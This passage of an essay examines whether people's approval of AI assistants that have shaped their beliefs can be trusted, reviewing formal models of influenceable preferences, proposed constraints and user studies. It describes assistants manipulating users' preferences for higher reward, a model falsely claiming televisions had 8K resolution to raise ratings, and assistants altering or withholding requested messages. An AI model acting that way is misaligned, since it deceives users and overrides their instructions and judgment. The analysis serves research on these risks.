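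Guingrich and colleagues use a psychological model in which beliefs form a network, so a change to a central belief spreads to its neighbours. When the user eventually asks herself whether her partner respects her, she will probably check the belief against everything else she thinks about him and find that it fits. But she may hold some of those other beliefs only because she accepted this one. Careful reflection could then leave her more confident without giving her any new evidence.

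People acquire many beliefs from friends in much the same way. Guingrich and colleagues think AI systems differ because they generate or frame claims in ways the user would not have come up with alone, rather than merely passing on a belief that someone already holds. That doesn't seem enough, since clever friends do this too. Their distinction between offloading a belief and delegating an inquiry is more useful. Someone who asks for the arguments about a policy and then makes up her own mind has delegated the inquiry, while someone who holds a belief because the system keeps affirming it has offloaded the belief. On this account, Irene has offloaded her belief in a plot if it would fade once the daily confirmations stopped.

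Sycophantic advice swayed people just as much when they thought an AI had written it, so concealment can't be the whole difference, and disclosure is at best a partial remedy.

Most chatbot users use one of a few systems, and Guingrich and colleagues warn that an update to one of these could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. People have long had similar worries about newspapers and school curricula, which also reach millions. A chatbot's wide reach makes an independent second opinion harder for Maya to find, though it does not by itself make her approval less trustworthy. If she asks her sister whether she has become too harsh, and her sister takes her own quarrels to the same assistant, the two may agree because it has influenced them both.

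The most important difference seems to be that the AI system can also supply the reflection on its own influence. The violin pupil can play for another teacher, and the woman in therapy can talk to a friend about her therapist, but Irene may ask the assistant itself whether it has been right about her colleagues. Guingrich and colleagues note that a system with memory bases its answers partly on earlier conversations, which makes them more likely to agree with what the user already believes, and that users tend to look for confirmation anyway. Irene's review would then add little to what the original influence contained.

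Human cases support this diagnosis. People distrust a cult member's approval of the cult mainly because the cult has both changed his beliefs and supplied everyone he discusses them with. They distrust a woman's approval of a husband who has gradually cut her off from her friends for the same reason. A good music teacher does almost the opposite, because she trains her pupil's ear well enough for the pupil to notice when the teacher plays out of tune. Irene's new belief could hardly lead her to fault the assistant for anything except not warning her about the plot sooner.

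So the circularity objection applies more to some AI-shaped endorsements than to others. If an assistant taught Tomas to recognise evasive sentences, it would have shaped his standards, but he could use those standards to criticise its drafts. His approval would then deserve about as much weight as the violin pupil's.

### Approval from the earlier self

The most direct fix is to rely on what the person would have said before the influence began. Tomas would have been dismayed by the arrangement then, and the assistant had no part in forming that opinion. Beth, before she was brainwashed, would likewise have thrown the brainwashers out.

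But earlier selves have also been influenced. Rhonda, the business owner who credited a chatbot with helping her to recognise spiritual abuse, left a religious cult. If someone had asked her, while she was still a loyal member, whether she would accept an assistant that might lead her out, she might well have refused. Relying on her earlier self would then have protected the cult's influence from the chatbot's simply because the cult had influenced her first.

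### Approval from both selves

Requiring a person's earlier and later selves to agree on a change guards against an earlier self who can't imagine the change and a later self who can't judge it independently. This requirement suits changes that are hard to reverse, and a numerical model can make the disagreement between the selves precise. But it also gives each self a veto, so it would have kept Rhonda in her cult, because she would have rejected leaving while she was still loyal.

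The rule can also be too permissive. Irene was already suspicious before she opened the app. She would gladly have accepted an assistant that would help her find out what her colleagues were up to, and she is glad now, so she approves both before and after. Telling her beforehand that she would end up believing in a plot that didn't exist would presumably change her answer, but then the result would depend on the information about her colleagues, not on the agreement between her earlier and later selves.

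Gradual change is a loophole here too. If the developer asked Maya every Sunday, she might approve of each week's small change, although in January she would not have accepted the standards she held by December. Comparing Maya only at the start and end would catch this, but someone would have to decide when the influence began.

### Approval of the process

A person can also approve of a result while condemning how it came about. In one of Howard's examples, a parent gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent should not have gambled it. Asking about the process can therefore reveal a complaint that asking only about the result would miss. Tomas may have such a complaint if he is uneasy about having drifted out of editing.

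This repair fails for the new Beth. She thinks nothing matters more than philosophy, so when she learns what the dean did, she thanks him. Her standards for judging processes changed along with everything else. Something similar may happen on a small scale in ordinary use of AI. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people who talked to a model about their relationships became more accepting of others turning to chatbots for care and friendship.

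It would help to ask the earlier self in advance which ways of changing her values she would accept. She can't know what it would be like to have different values, but she can answer that question. The original Beth could agree to argument and long experience and rule out brainwashing. Even the loyal Rhonda might have accepted an assistant that answered her questions honestly, though she would have refused one that promised to end her faith. Combining the two repairs seems to me better than using either alone. It would still fail for a member whose cult had taught her that all outside information is harmful.

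### Approval from an independent standpoint

An outsider whose beliefs the assistant has not shaped can remove the circularity completely. A colleague of Irene's could explain the mailing list in two minutes. The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for assistants could also do this, since they would not change whenever a particular user's preferences did. Finding outsiders whom the assistant has not influenced is a separate practical problem.

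Independence has a drawback, though, as a disagreement between Harman and Howard illustrates. Harman discusses parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that allows many deaf people to understand speech. If they decline, he will probably grow into a deaf adult who is glad they declined. She accepts that his gladness would be reasonable, but thinks they should choose the implant because deafness closes off more than deaf culture provides. Howard does not share this intuition, and says many members of the Deaf community would not either. About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may find life as a deaf adult hard to imagine.

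A panel of hearing people would be independent of deaf culture, and might therefore know too little about it to judge. Being deaf has shaped deaf adults' approval of deaf life, but they also know from experience what that life is like. The panel would be wrong to treat its lack of that knowledge as impartiality and overrule them.

The same difficulty can arise with assistants. Daniel, who has severe dyslexia, might let an assistant handle nearly all his reading and writing and come to think of this as no stranger than wearing glasses. Reviewers who had always read easily could see his reliance as a loss and recommend that he practise more. The assistant would not have influenced them, but they would not know what reading his post was like for him without it.

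## A formal model of which self judges

Repairing the endorsement test means choosing a judge: the earlier self, both selves, or somebody the assistant has not influenced. A developer that trains an assistant also chooses one, even if unknowingly, because training needs a score and the score has to reflect somebody's preferences. If the assistant can change those preferences, it can change its own score. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this *performative target shift*. A mathematical model makes it easier to see which self each kind of training favours.

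### Preferences that an assistant can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action *a* in the current state *s*, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a number. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants and normally stays fixed.

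Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They add a variable *θ* for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person scores events, including beliefs and moods. Each *θ* has its own reward function. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probability

P(*sₜ₊₁*, *θₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *θₜ*, *aₜ*)

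The same event can therefore have several scores, one from each self the person might be. If one policy is best by every self's scores, the developer can choose it. Otherwise, the situation is what Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide whose scores count, because the mathematics does not determine this. Once they have decided, the task becomes an ordinary decision process again.

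In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently gives −100 to each step with conspiracy theories and 10 to each step without them. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would give 100 to each step with them. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, they earn 100 and doing nothing earns 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

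Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the changed self's long-run average score can exceed the best average available without the change, a system that adds up scores in this way will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, clickbait pleases people today but reduces their trust later, and a system that plans only one step ahead ignores that later loss.

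### Two assistants for Tomas

Suppose Tomas could have had either of two assistants when he still edited his drafts. A coaching assistant comments on what he writes. A directive assistant decides what he should say to his sister and writes it for him. The invented figures below give each assistant's total value to Tomas as he was then, and to a Tomas who has come to care more about calm than about speaking for himself.

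| | Earlier self | Changed self |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 6 | 3 |
| Directing | 2 | 9 |

Directing changes people like Tomas with probability 0.8, while coaching changes nobody. Each self gives a policy the same score whether or not the change happens, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

The earlier self prefers coaching, 6 to 2. But suppose that the developer asks whichever self exists at the end. Coaching still scores 6, because nobody has changed, while directing scores

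0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

A developer that trained for satisfaction at the end would therefore build the directive assistant. That assistant's advantage comes entirely from changing people. If it changed fewer than four in seven, it would score below 6, and the developer could raise its score by making the change more reliable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight training objectives. The table's last column applies each one to Tomas, assuming that the scores build up evenly over time and that he would not change without an assistant.

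| Objective | Whose scores count | Similar practice or proposal | Choice for Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each moment | Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time | Directing, if he changes early enough |
| Final | The self at the end | Training on human feedback | Directing |
| Initial | The self at the start | Learning a reward function once, then optimising it | Coaching |
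| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the system | Some research on recommender systems | Coaching |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Proposed by Carroll and colleagues | Coaching |
| Myopic | The present self, one step ahead | Recommender systems that look only at the next click; training on human feedback | Coaching |
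| Privileged | One self that somebody considers correct | Coherent extrapolated volition | Whatever that self prefers |
| No worse than inaction | Every self he could become | Proposed by Carroll and colleagues | Depends on the value of having no AI |

Training on human feedback appears twice because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, people judge from the end of the answer. If each answer is a step, training optimizes only for the next answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that all these matches are approximate. The matches assume, for instance, that the system can tell which cognitive state someone is in. In practice, the people who rate answers often didn't ask the questions, so the system's incentive may be to influence the rater.

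Using the initial self as the judge can keep people stuck in their old patterns, though it looks like the safest choice. Großmann argues that anyone assessing an AI system should use a target fixed in advance, as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. But Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

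Relying on the initial self doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. Another of their characters, Derek, has always wanted to be a poet. If an assistant pushed him into it, he would come to hate the life and rate it −10 at every step. An assistant trained on his original ambition would still push him into it and keep encouraging him.

The final and real-time objectives also have the problem of comparing scores from different selves. If the changed Tomas's scores were half as large, 1.5 for coaching and 4.5 for directing, he would still rate directing three times as high as coaching. But directing's final score would fall from 7.6 to 4, and coaching would score higher. Carroll and colleagues describe a starker case in which both selves would rather the system did nothing. The original self gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self gives them 25 and 20. A system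 that maximises real-time scores influences the person at every step except the last, because the influenced self scores both options higher.

### No worse than inaction

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids these comparisons between selves. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if, for every self the person could become,

value of the policy to that self ≥ value of no AI to that self

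If several policies pass, the system chooses one such that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

Suppose that having no AI is worth 4 to the earlier Tomas and 2 to the changed one. Coaching passes because it is worth more than that to both, 6 to the earlier self and 3 to the changed one. Directing fails because it is worth only 2 to the earlier self. The system therefore coaches him, although the changed self would have preferred directing by a wide margin.

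The rule permits some influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but every possible Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. An assistant may therefore push Taylor towards either career.

If the changed Tomas valued having no AI at 4 instead of 2, coaching would fail, because he values it at only 3. The higher value is plausible, since someone used to receiving finished letters might find constant comments on his drafts more tiring than having no assistant. Directing would still fail by the earlier Tomas's values, so only inaction would pass.

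This is an odd reason to deny Tomas a coach. Coaching changes nobody, so if Tomas had a coach, the self who objects to coaching would never exist. That self counts only because the rule includes every self that *some* available policy could produce, and the directive policy could produce him. If the developer made the system incapable of directing people, the changed self would no longer count and coaching would pass again, although the coaching itself would be the same.

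Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations inaction may be the only policy that passes. They suggest this may be a reason to reconsider whether to build the system at all. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that the rule would often recommend inaction in real use, and that judging changes in preferences requires a further standard.

The rule extends the requirement that a person's earlier and later selves both approve. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers that requirement for nudges but thinks that it has problems. He turns instead to a theory that combines the preferences of different selves by giving each a weight. If the earlier Tomas has weight *w* and the changed one has weight 1 − *w*, coaching is better than directing when

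6*w* + 3(1 − *w*) > 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

which means when *w* is above 0.6. This avoids giving any self a veto, but somebody has to defend the weights, and the scores of the two selves must again be comparable.

### Dissatisfaction judged at the end

Kanwal and Tran turn reflective endorsement into a constraint. Their system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but may use only policies that meet certain conditions on how they change the person. Let *τ* be the whole course of events up to a final time *T*, and *θ_T* the person's preferences at that time. The reflective endorsement constraint is

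*D*(*τ*; *θ_T*) ≤ *ε*

where *D* is the person's dissatisfaction with everything that has happened, judged from their final preferences, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would now prefer a "readily available revision" of what happened.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure *D*. A simple measure would be the score of the best available policy minus the score of the policy the person got, both as scored by the final self. If directing has changed Tomas, *D* is 9 − 9 = 0. In the one case in five where he remains unchanged, it is 6 − 2 = 4. With any tolerance below 4, directing passes in 80 percent of cases. Coaching passes in every case, but so would a directive assistant that changed everyone, which is the circularity objection.

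The constraint is also hard to apply in practice, because it concerns what actually happened and the developer must choose a policy beforehand. The developer could instead limit average dissatisfaction, which for directing is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With a tolerance of 1, the directive assistant would then pass outright, and the fifth of its users who did not change would have no protection.

The result also depends on which revisions count as readily available. If the developer had never offered coaching, the unchanged Tomas could compare directing only with having no AI, and his dissatisfaction would fall from 4 to 2. Offering people fewer alternatives would make the constraint easier to meet.

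Judging afterwards works better when people's preferences stay the same. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models to advise simulated shoppers who could not see all the product details. One model trained on ratings given right after the conversation learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero. When the shoppers gave their ratings after learning what they had bought, satisfaction and real benefit rose together.

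This method corrects false expectations because a shopper who wanted 8K resolution still wants it when the television arrives, and so can be disappointed. The changed Tomas won't be disappointed, because he got the calm he now wants, and learning more about the outcome would only confirm that.

Irene's problem is a false belief, which Kanwal and Tran address with a separate constraint that expected error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not increase. This would exclude an assistant that strengthened her belief in a plot, however much she approved of the assistant. But the constraint covers only factual errors, so it would do little for Tomas.

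Their framework also uses a standard besides endorsement. The well-being that the system tries to improve includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences. Someone would have to specify those dimensions, so the framework relies partly on a theory of flourishing.

### A cap on preference change

Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence does not depend on approval at all. It compares the system's policy with a baseline policy, which represents how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. At each time *t*,

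Δ(*t*) = distance between the average *θₜ* under the system and the average *θₜ* under the baseline

A policy passes if Δ(*t*) never exceeds a maximum *δ* and the sum of Δ(*t*) over all times stays within a budget *B*.

The number 0 represents the earlier Tomas's preferences and 1 represents the changed Tomas's. The baseline is no AI, which changes nobody. Coaching has a distance of 0 from the baseline, and directing has a distance of 0.8. A maximum distance of 0.5 excludes directing whatever the changed Tomas thinks of it, so an assistant cannot get around the limit by making people approve.

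But the cap also excludes good changes of the same size. Suppose a man has barely left his house for a year and would rather stay in, and an AI system offers him therapy that gives 80 percent of people like him a lasting wish to go out. If he prefers having the therapy to going without it, both before and after, then it is no worse than inaction for either self. But its distance is 0.8, the same as the directive assistant's, so the cap excludes both.

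The budget makes things worse for therapy that works, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. The change would use up 8 units if it lasted ten weeks, but only 1.6 if the man relapsed after two.

Comparing averages has a different weakness, because opposite changes cancel out. If an assistant made half its users more suspicious of their partners and the other half more trusting by the same amount, the measured influence would be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares all the ways people's preferences might develop and how likely each one is.

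The cap does help with gradual change. Kanwal and Tran describe *δ* as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far a person has moved from the baseline at any moment. A slow drift like Maya's could therefore exceed the limit even if no single week's shift was large.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. For therapy, the developer could compare the system with a good human therapist. If the therapist would also have changed 80 percent of patients, the distance falls to zero and the therapy passes. But if the developer compared the directive assistant with a domineering friend who took over people's letters just as effectively, the assistant would pass too. To explain why the therapist is a fair comparison and the friend isn't, the developer would need some view about which changes are good or which kinds of influence are legitimate.

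Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for some educational uses. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They think intervention may be necessary in such cases to preserve agency.

Even doing nothing can be hard to define, because a news feed has to show something, and an assistant that stays silent when someone asks for help may influence them too. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

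### Choices outside the mathematics

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they have not settled how to represent preferences, how to measure dissatisfaction and distance, where to set the tolerances, or which baseline to use. They regard these as partly moral choices. Better data could help a developer estimate how many people would be changed by directing, but it couldn't show how much change is too much.

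Carroll and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that the developer already knows every self's scores and how each action would change the person. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same scores. Many people would be happier with the trainer nudging Diana than with the feed converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

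A developer could add more information, such as whether the influence is honest, but would have to decide which information matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar question about people whose moral preferences change over time. Their later answers deserve more weight if their preferences have become better formed, but a developer might reasonably ignore other changes.

The model also cannot directly represent what people think about being influenced. Its reward functions score what happens in the world, not the change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions could let each self score the change as well. The earlier Tomas could then object to being steered, but the changed Tomas might be as grateful for it as the brainwashed Beth.

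## How to obtain endorsement the system has not shaped

Tomas's gratitude after he changed would mean more if he could easily have withheld it. A useful procedure makes people less likely to approve of an influence that served them badly. It can do this by changing when people are asked, what they are told first, or who asks them.

### Permission given in advance

Tomas could have told the assistant in January to comment on his drafts but never write them, even if he later begged. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes a programmer who did something similar. The programmer wanted to learn how a project fitted together and told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

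Many people want this kind of restraint. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Nobody had to use the limits, but 89 percent of those offered them did. This group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, and its members were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for another three weeks. The researchers had helped them choose limits that matched their own ideal, and expect that the effect would have been smaller if they had only offered the feature.

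Advance permission becomes a problem when the person has since learned something new. Suppose Tomas's father has a stroke in March and four relatives need to be told by evening. Tomas did not foresee this in January, and a sensible rule would allow an exception. But he might type exactly the same request on an ordinary evening when he is just tired.

The phone limits suggest a partial answer. A new limit took effect the next day, and participants usually could not override one on the spot. If Tomas's changes to his rule also took effect the next morning, except in emergencies, he would normally still want a change based on something he had learned, but not one he had made because he was tired. The delay would not protect against slow changes in what he wants. An expiry date would make him reconsider the rule, but by then the assistant may have influenced his judgment.

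An assistant can also act on permission that nobody gave. Yang had six models discuss an employee's removal with a simulated executive for ten rounds, then asked for a message that contradicted the position each model had reached with the executive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the message in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models received such requests without the earlier conversation and complied all 130 times. So the earlier conversation explains why models withheld the message, although the executive had never asked them to hold to the agreed position. Even if Tomas once mentioned that he would like to be more direct, that does not authorise an assistant to refuse him a letter in June.

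### A later verdict, away from the assistant

Waiting before asking people for their endorsement allows time for consequences to occur. It may also let people notice effects that they missed at first. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. They felt no more competent or autonomous than a comparison group when the two weeks ended, but they did feel more so two weeks after that.

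Delay only helps if the influence fades or something contradicts it in the meantime. Irene could spend a month's delay collecting more of what she takes to be proof of the plot. If Tomas keeps sending the assistant's letters while he waits, he will be more under its influence when he answers than he was at the start, so he would have to stop using it before the wait begins.

### Stopping before judging

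Economists tested breaks from social media before anyone tested breaks from chatbots. Allcott and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, a four-week break from Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. They estimate that this is between a quarter and two-fifths of the gain people typically get from therapy or self-help programmes. A later and much larger experiment with five-week breaks from Facebook or Instagram found a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations. Its main samples contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). The Facebook users came from 10.6 million people the researchers had invited.

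In their 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. Use fell by 39 percent during the three paid weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 8 percent below the control group's. Habits evidently take weeks to weaken or return, so a verdict after one weekend without an app would come too early. The researchers estimate that people would use social media 31 percent less if they had no self-control problems, though about 42 percent of participants did not want to change their phone use.

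The closest equivalent for chatbots is a trial that Zhao and colleagues ran between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the trial. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some of them asked friends or relatives questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. Both groups spent about the same amount of time working.

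These results don't show what the participants thought of their old habit, because the main questions were about feelings and behaviour. In written answers about their social lives, 42 percent of the abstainers described little or no change, about as many as described an improvement. Two weeks after the trial, the abstainers said they were using AI less than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records some shared showed no significant difference. The trial included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. About 19 percent of the people who finished in the two-week group broke the rules, and a quarter of the comparison group dropped out.

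*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) focused more on what stopping was like than on outcomes. Ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, went without language models for four working days and kept a diary. Participants compared the experience to losing a dishwasher or a car. They put off tasks until the study ended, and asking other people for help felt like imposing on them. But they also felt that their work was their own again, and had a clearer idea of which skills mattered to them.

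Two of the ten regarded the same dependence differently. One graduate student came close to reflective endorsement when she concluded that she was a researcher, not a developer, so learning to write code unaided was not worth her time. Another student said she could not do her coding assignments without ChatGPT and did not really have the will to learn. She would not have joined the study if an assignment had been due that week.

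Withdrawal can distort the verdict for or against the system. On the third day Tomas may be staring at an empty page, worried about his father, and say that he needs the assistant back. This shows that stopping is unpleasant, as it would be with any useful tool, but not whether he wants to depend on it. Distress can also turn people against a system. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* summarises a post by a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion before an update made it colder. The user felt rejected and manipulated, went through something like grief, and left. A verdict given that week would have been mostly about how the relationship ended.

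Tomas might also misjudge his ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, those who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Tomas's first unaided letters may therefore be worse than those he could write after some practice, and he could easily take them as proof that he was never good at writing letters.

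### Telling people how the influence worked

If approval depends on not knowing how an influence worked, an explanation should end it. People can miss what an assistant has done. In another of Yang's experiments, 360 people managed an imaginary investment, decided to withdraw from it, and told an assistant to write the cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant was scripted to write a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. People in this group were no more inclined to think the assistant had tried to change their minds than people whose assistant had obeyed. Yet 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

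A notice that the letter departed from the request might have been enough for those 11. Yang recommends such a notice, along with a requirement for explicit approval. Similarly, someone could show Tomas what he typed beside what the assistant wrote, with a record of how his editing declined.

It is much harder to tell him *why* it worked. The assistant may have appealed to his fear of his sister, or he may just have been busy. It's possible that nobody knows, and a confident but false explanation could turn him against an arrangement that suits him. Even a true explanation might fail if the influence has changed what he objects to. Christman's condition has the same weakness.

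### People who never had the assistant

In the investment experiment, 70 percent of the people who received the altered letter ended up preferring suspension to cancellation. In the comparison group, whose assistant wrote exactly what they asked for, 43 percent also changed their minds. Attributing every change in the first group to the altered letter would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

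Judging Tomas's contentment requires a comparison of this kind. If people with similar families and no assistant also gave up writing difficult letters and don't miss it, the assistant may have had little to do with his change of heart. If most of them still write and would hate to stop, the assistant is a more likely cause. But he may always have disliked writing more than they did, and started using an assistant for that reason. A developer could address this problem by randomly giving consenting new users either an assistant that writes letters or one that only comments on them.

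People without AI are also becoming hard to find. Zhao and colleagues expect this to rule out many experiments that introduce people to AI for the first time, and their own comparison group was made up of regular users who stopped using AI for a day. Averages also hide differences between people. In HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*, John Torous, a co-author of the research it covers, calls the averages encouraging but the variation between people "tremendous". A comparison can suggest what an assistant probably changed in Tomas, but people who have never had help with a letter may undervalue the calm that such help brings.

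### An independent questioner

The assistant is a poor choice to question Tomas. When Yang invited the six models to give their opinion before the executive acted, 268 of 270 answers took a position based on the earlier conversation. Tomas's assistant would likewise base its advice on his earlier conversations with it. A new conversation with memory switched off would avoid this, but it would not remove any tendency to please that the model learned in training. A friend who doesn't use the assistant would be a better choice than either the assistant or his sister, who has her own interest in what he writes.

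Even an independent questioner affects the answer. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make this point about politics in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. An ordinary poll collects quick reactions to options somebody else has chosen. A deliberative poll first gives people information and lets them argue, but usually still fixes the options. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of people's considered opinions to help a public understand itself, and they warn against treating the results as binding decisions. The same seems right for one person. Tomas's answer to his friend can help him decide what to do next, but his developer should not treat it as grounds for locking his settings.

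### Reflection led by an AI

Few people have a suitable friend with a free afternoon, so developers may offer an AI to do the questioning. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that helps people work out what they value and then predicts their judgments. In one study, 21 people decided whether a character gathering apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. The system worked as follows:

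1. The person commented on a few varied examples of the character's behaviour.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was relying on, and suggested others to consider.
3. The person replied, and could go back and revise the earlier comments.
4. The system asked about the example it was least sure of.
5. A language model used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgments of new examples.

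The predictions were right 68 percent of the time, on a measure that corrects for uneven numbers of respectful and disrespectful examples. A version without the reflective dialogue scored 59 percent. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the figures were 65 percent with the dialogue and 53 percent without it.

Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people express their preferences. But the system had to predict judgments that participants gave after the dialogue, and several participants said in interviews that its guesses and suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people moving towards ideas the system had given them. Collecting judgments before the dialogue as well, or giving different people different suggestions, would help to separate the two explanations.

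This need not be sinister, since a good teacher's questions also change people's minds. But it matters a great deal when we are trying to find out whether an AI has already changed someone's mind. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people understand themselves through AI, asks whether users of reflective systems are pursuing a future they chose or one that the system made convincing. A chatbot can shape the user's answer without suggesting anything new. In a Stanford study discussed on Springer Nature Communities, 36.3 percent of companion chatbots' messages restated the user's words in more polished and confident language. If Tomas wrote that he was "a bit uneasy, I suppose", and the chatbot replied that he felt he had lost his voice, he might well agree.

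Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, propose five principles for AI journaling apps that would limit the system's influence on what users endorse. The user should start the reflection, and the system should adjust how much it helps, leave room for several interpretations, show how it reached its own interpretation, and support the user's growth over time. They cite earlier research in which journal writers found unrequested prompts intrusive, and in which suggestions made after writing preserved the sense of authorship better than suggestions made during it.

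Kim and colleagues compared the principles with the features of six popular apps and surveyed users about the conflicts they found. They conclude that too much automation can erode people's ability to interpret their own lives. The comparison shows where current apps depart from the principles, but a trial would be needed to show that people reach more independent conclusions with an app that follows them more closely. The principle about growth draws on Aristotle's account of flourishing, so a developer that adopted all five principles would not be neutral about what makes a life good.

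Even well-designed prompts may lose their effect over time. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested them in single, controlled sessions, so it is unclear whether their effects last. People who see the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, or may come to reflect only when a system tells them to. Tomas would then depend on the system for prompts to reflect as well as for the help he already relied on.

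A fixed list of questions is safer than questions an AI improvises, and it may be enough to prompt reflection. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) cites an earlier program that prompted meaningful reflection by asking people scripted follow-up questions about their step counts.

### A protocol for Tomas

The following procedure combines these methods, but nobody has tested it, and its length is a guess. For four weeks, Tomas writes his own difficult messages or phones instead, and uses the assistant for everything else. He can stop with a day's notice, and emergencies involving his father are exempt. A friend who doesn't use the assistant asks him the questions from a written list.

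**Before.** The friend asks:

- How often do you hand over a message, and how has that changed in the past year?
- Have you ever tried to stop, and what happened?
- What do you want a letter to your sister to do?
- What would you have to discover to give the assistant up, or to keep it?

The first question is there because *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales of AI dependence did not match young adults' own accounts of it. How often they turned to a chatbot and how their behaviour changed seemed more informative than how long each session lasted. The last question makes Tomas commit himself before he knows the result. He then writes one letter unaided for comparison.

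After each message he notes what he wanted to say, whether he wrote, phoned or put it off, and how anxious he felt. The friend doesn't ask for a verdict yet. The notes will show whether his anxiety has passed by the time he gives his verdict.

At the end of the fourth week, the friend asks whether he wants to hand his letters over to the assistant again, and why. She then shows him some of his old requests beside the letters the assistant produced, and asks again. For two more weeks he can write alone, ask for comments or have the assistant write everything. Then she asks him a third time.

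| Result | Bearing on his dependence |
|---|---|
| He can now write a letter that says what he means, but still wants to hand the job over, and gives the same reasons all three times | For |
| His anxiety passes and he prefers his own letters, though they take longer | Against |
| He sees that the assistant often left out what he most wanted to say, and he minds | Against |
| He wants to write for himself but is back to finished letters within days | Against |
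| He still cannot write the letters, and says he doesn't care | Undecided |

New quarrels between Tomas and his sister would not decide the matter either way. He might see them as proof that he needs the assistant, or accept them as a result of finally telling her what he thinks. His answer to the third opening question should help show which.

Two explanations fit the last result equally well, so it doesn't settle the matter. Tomas may have judged, like the graduate student in South Korea, that the skill isn't worth his time. Or he may have stopped caring about something he can no longer do. A longer trial with some teaching might restore the skill and let him choose, but it would take months while his father is ill, and he could reasonably refuse.

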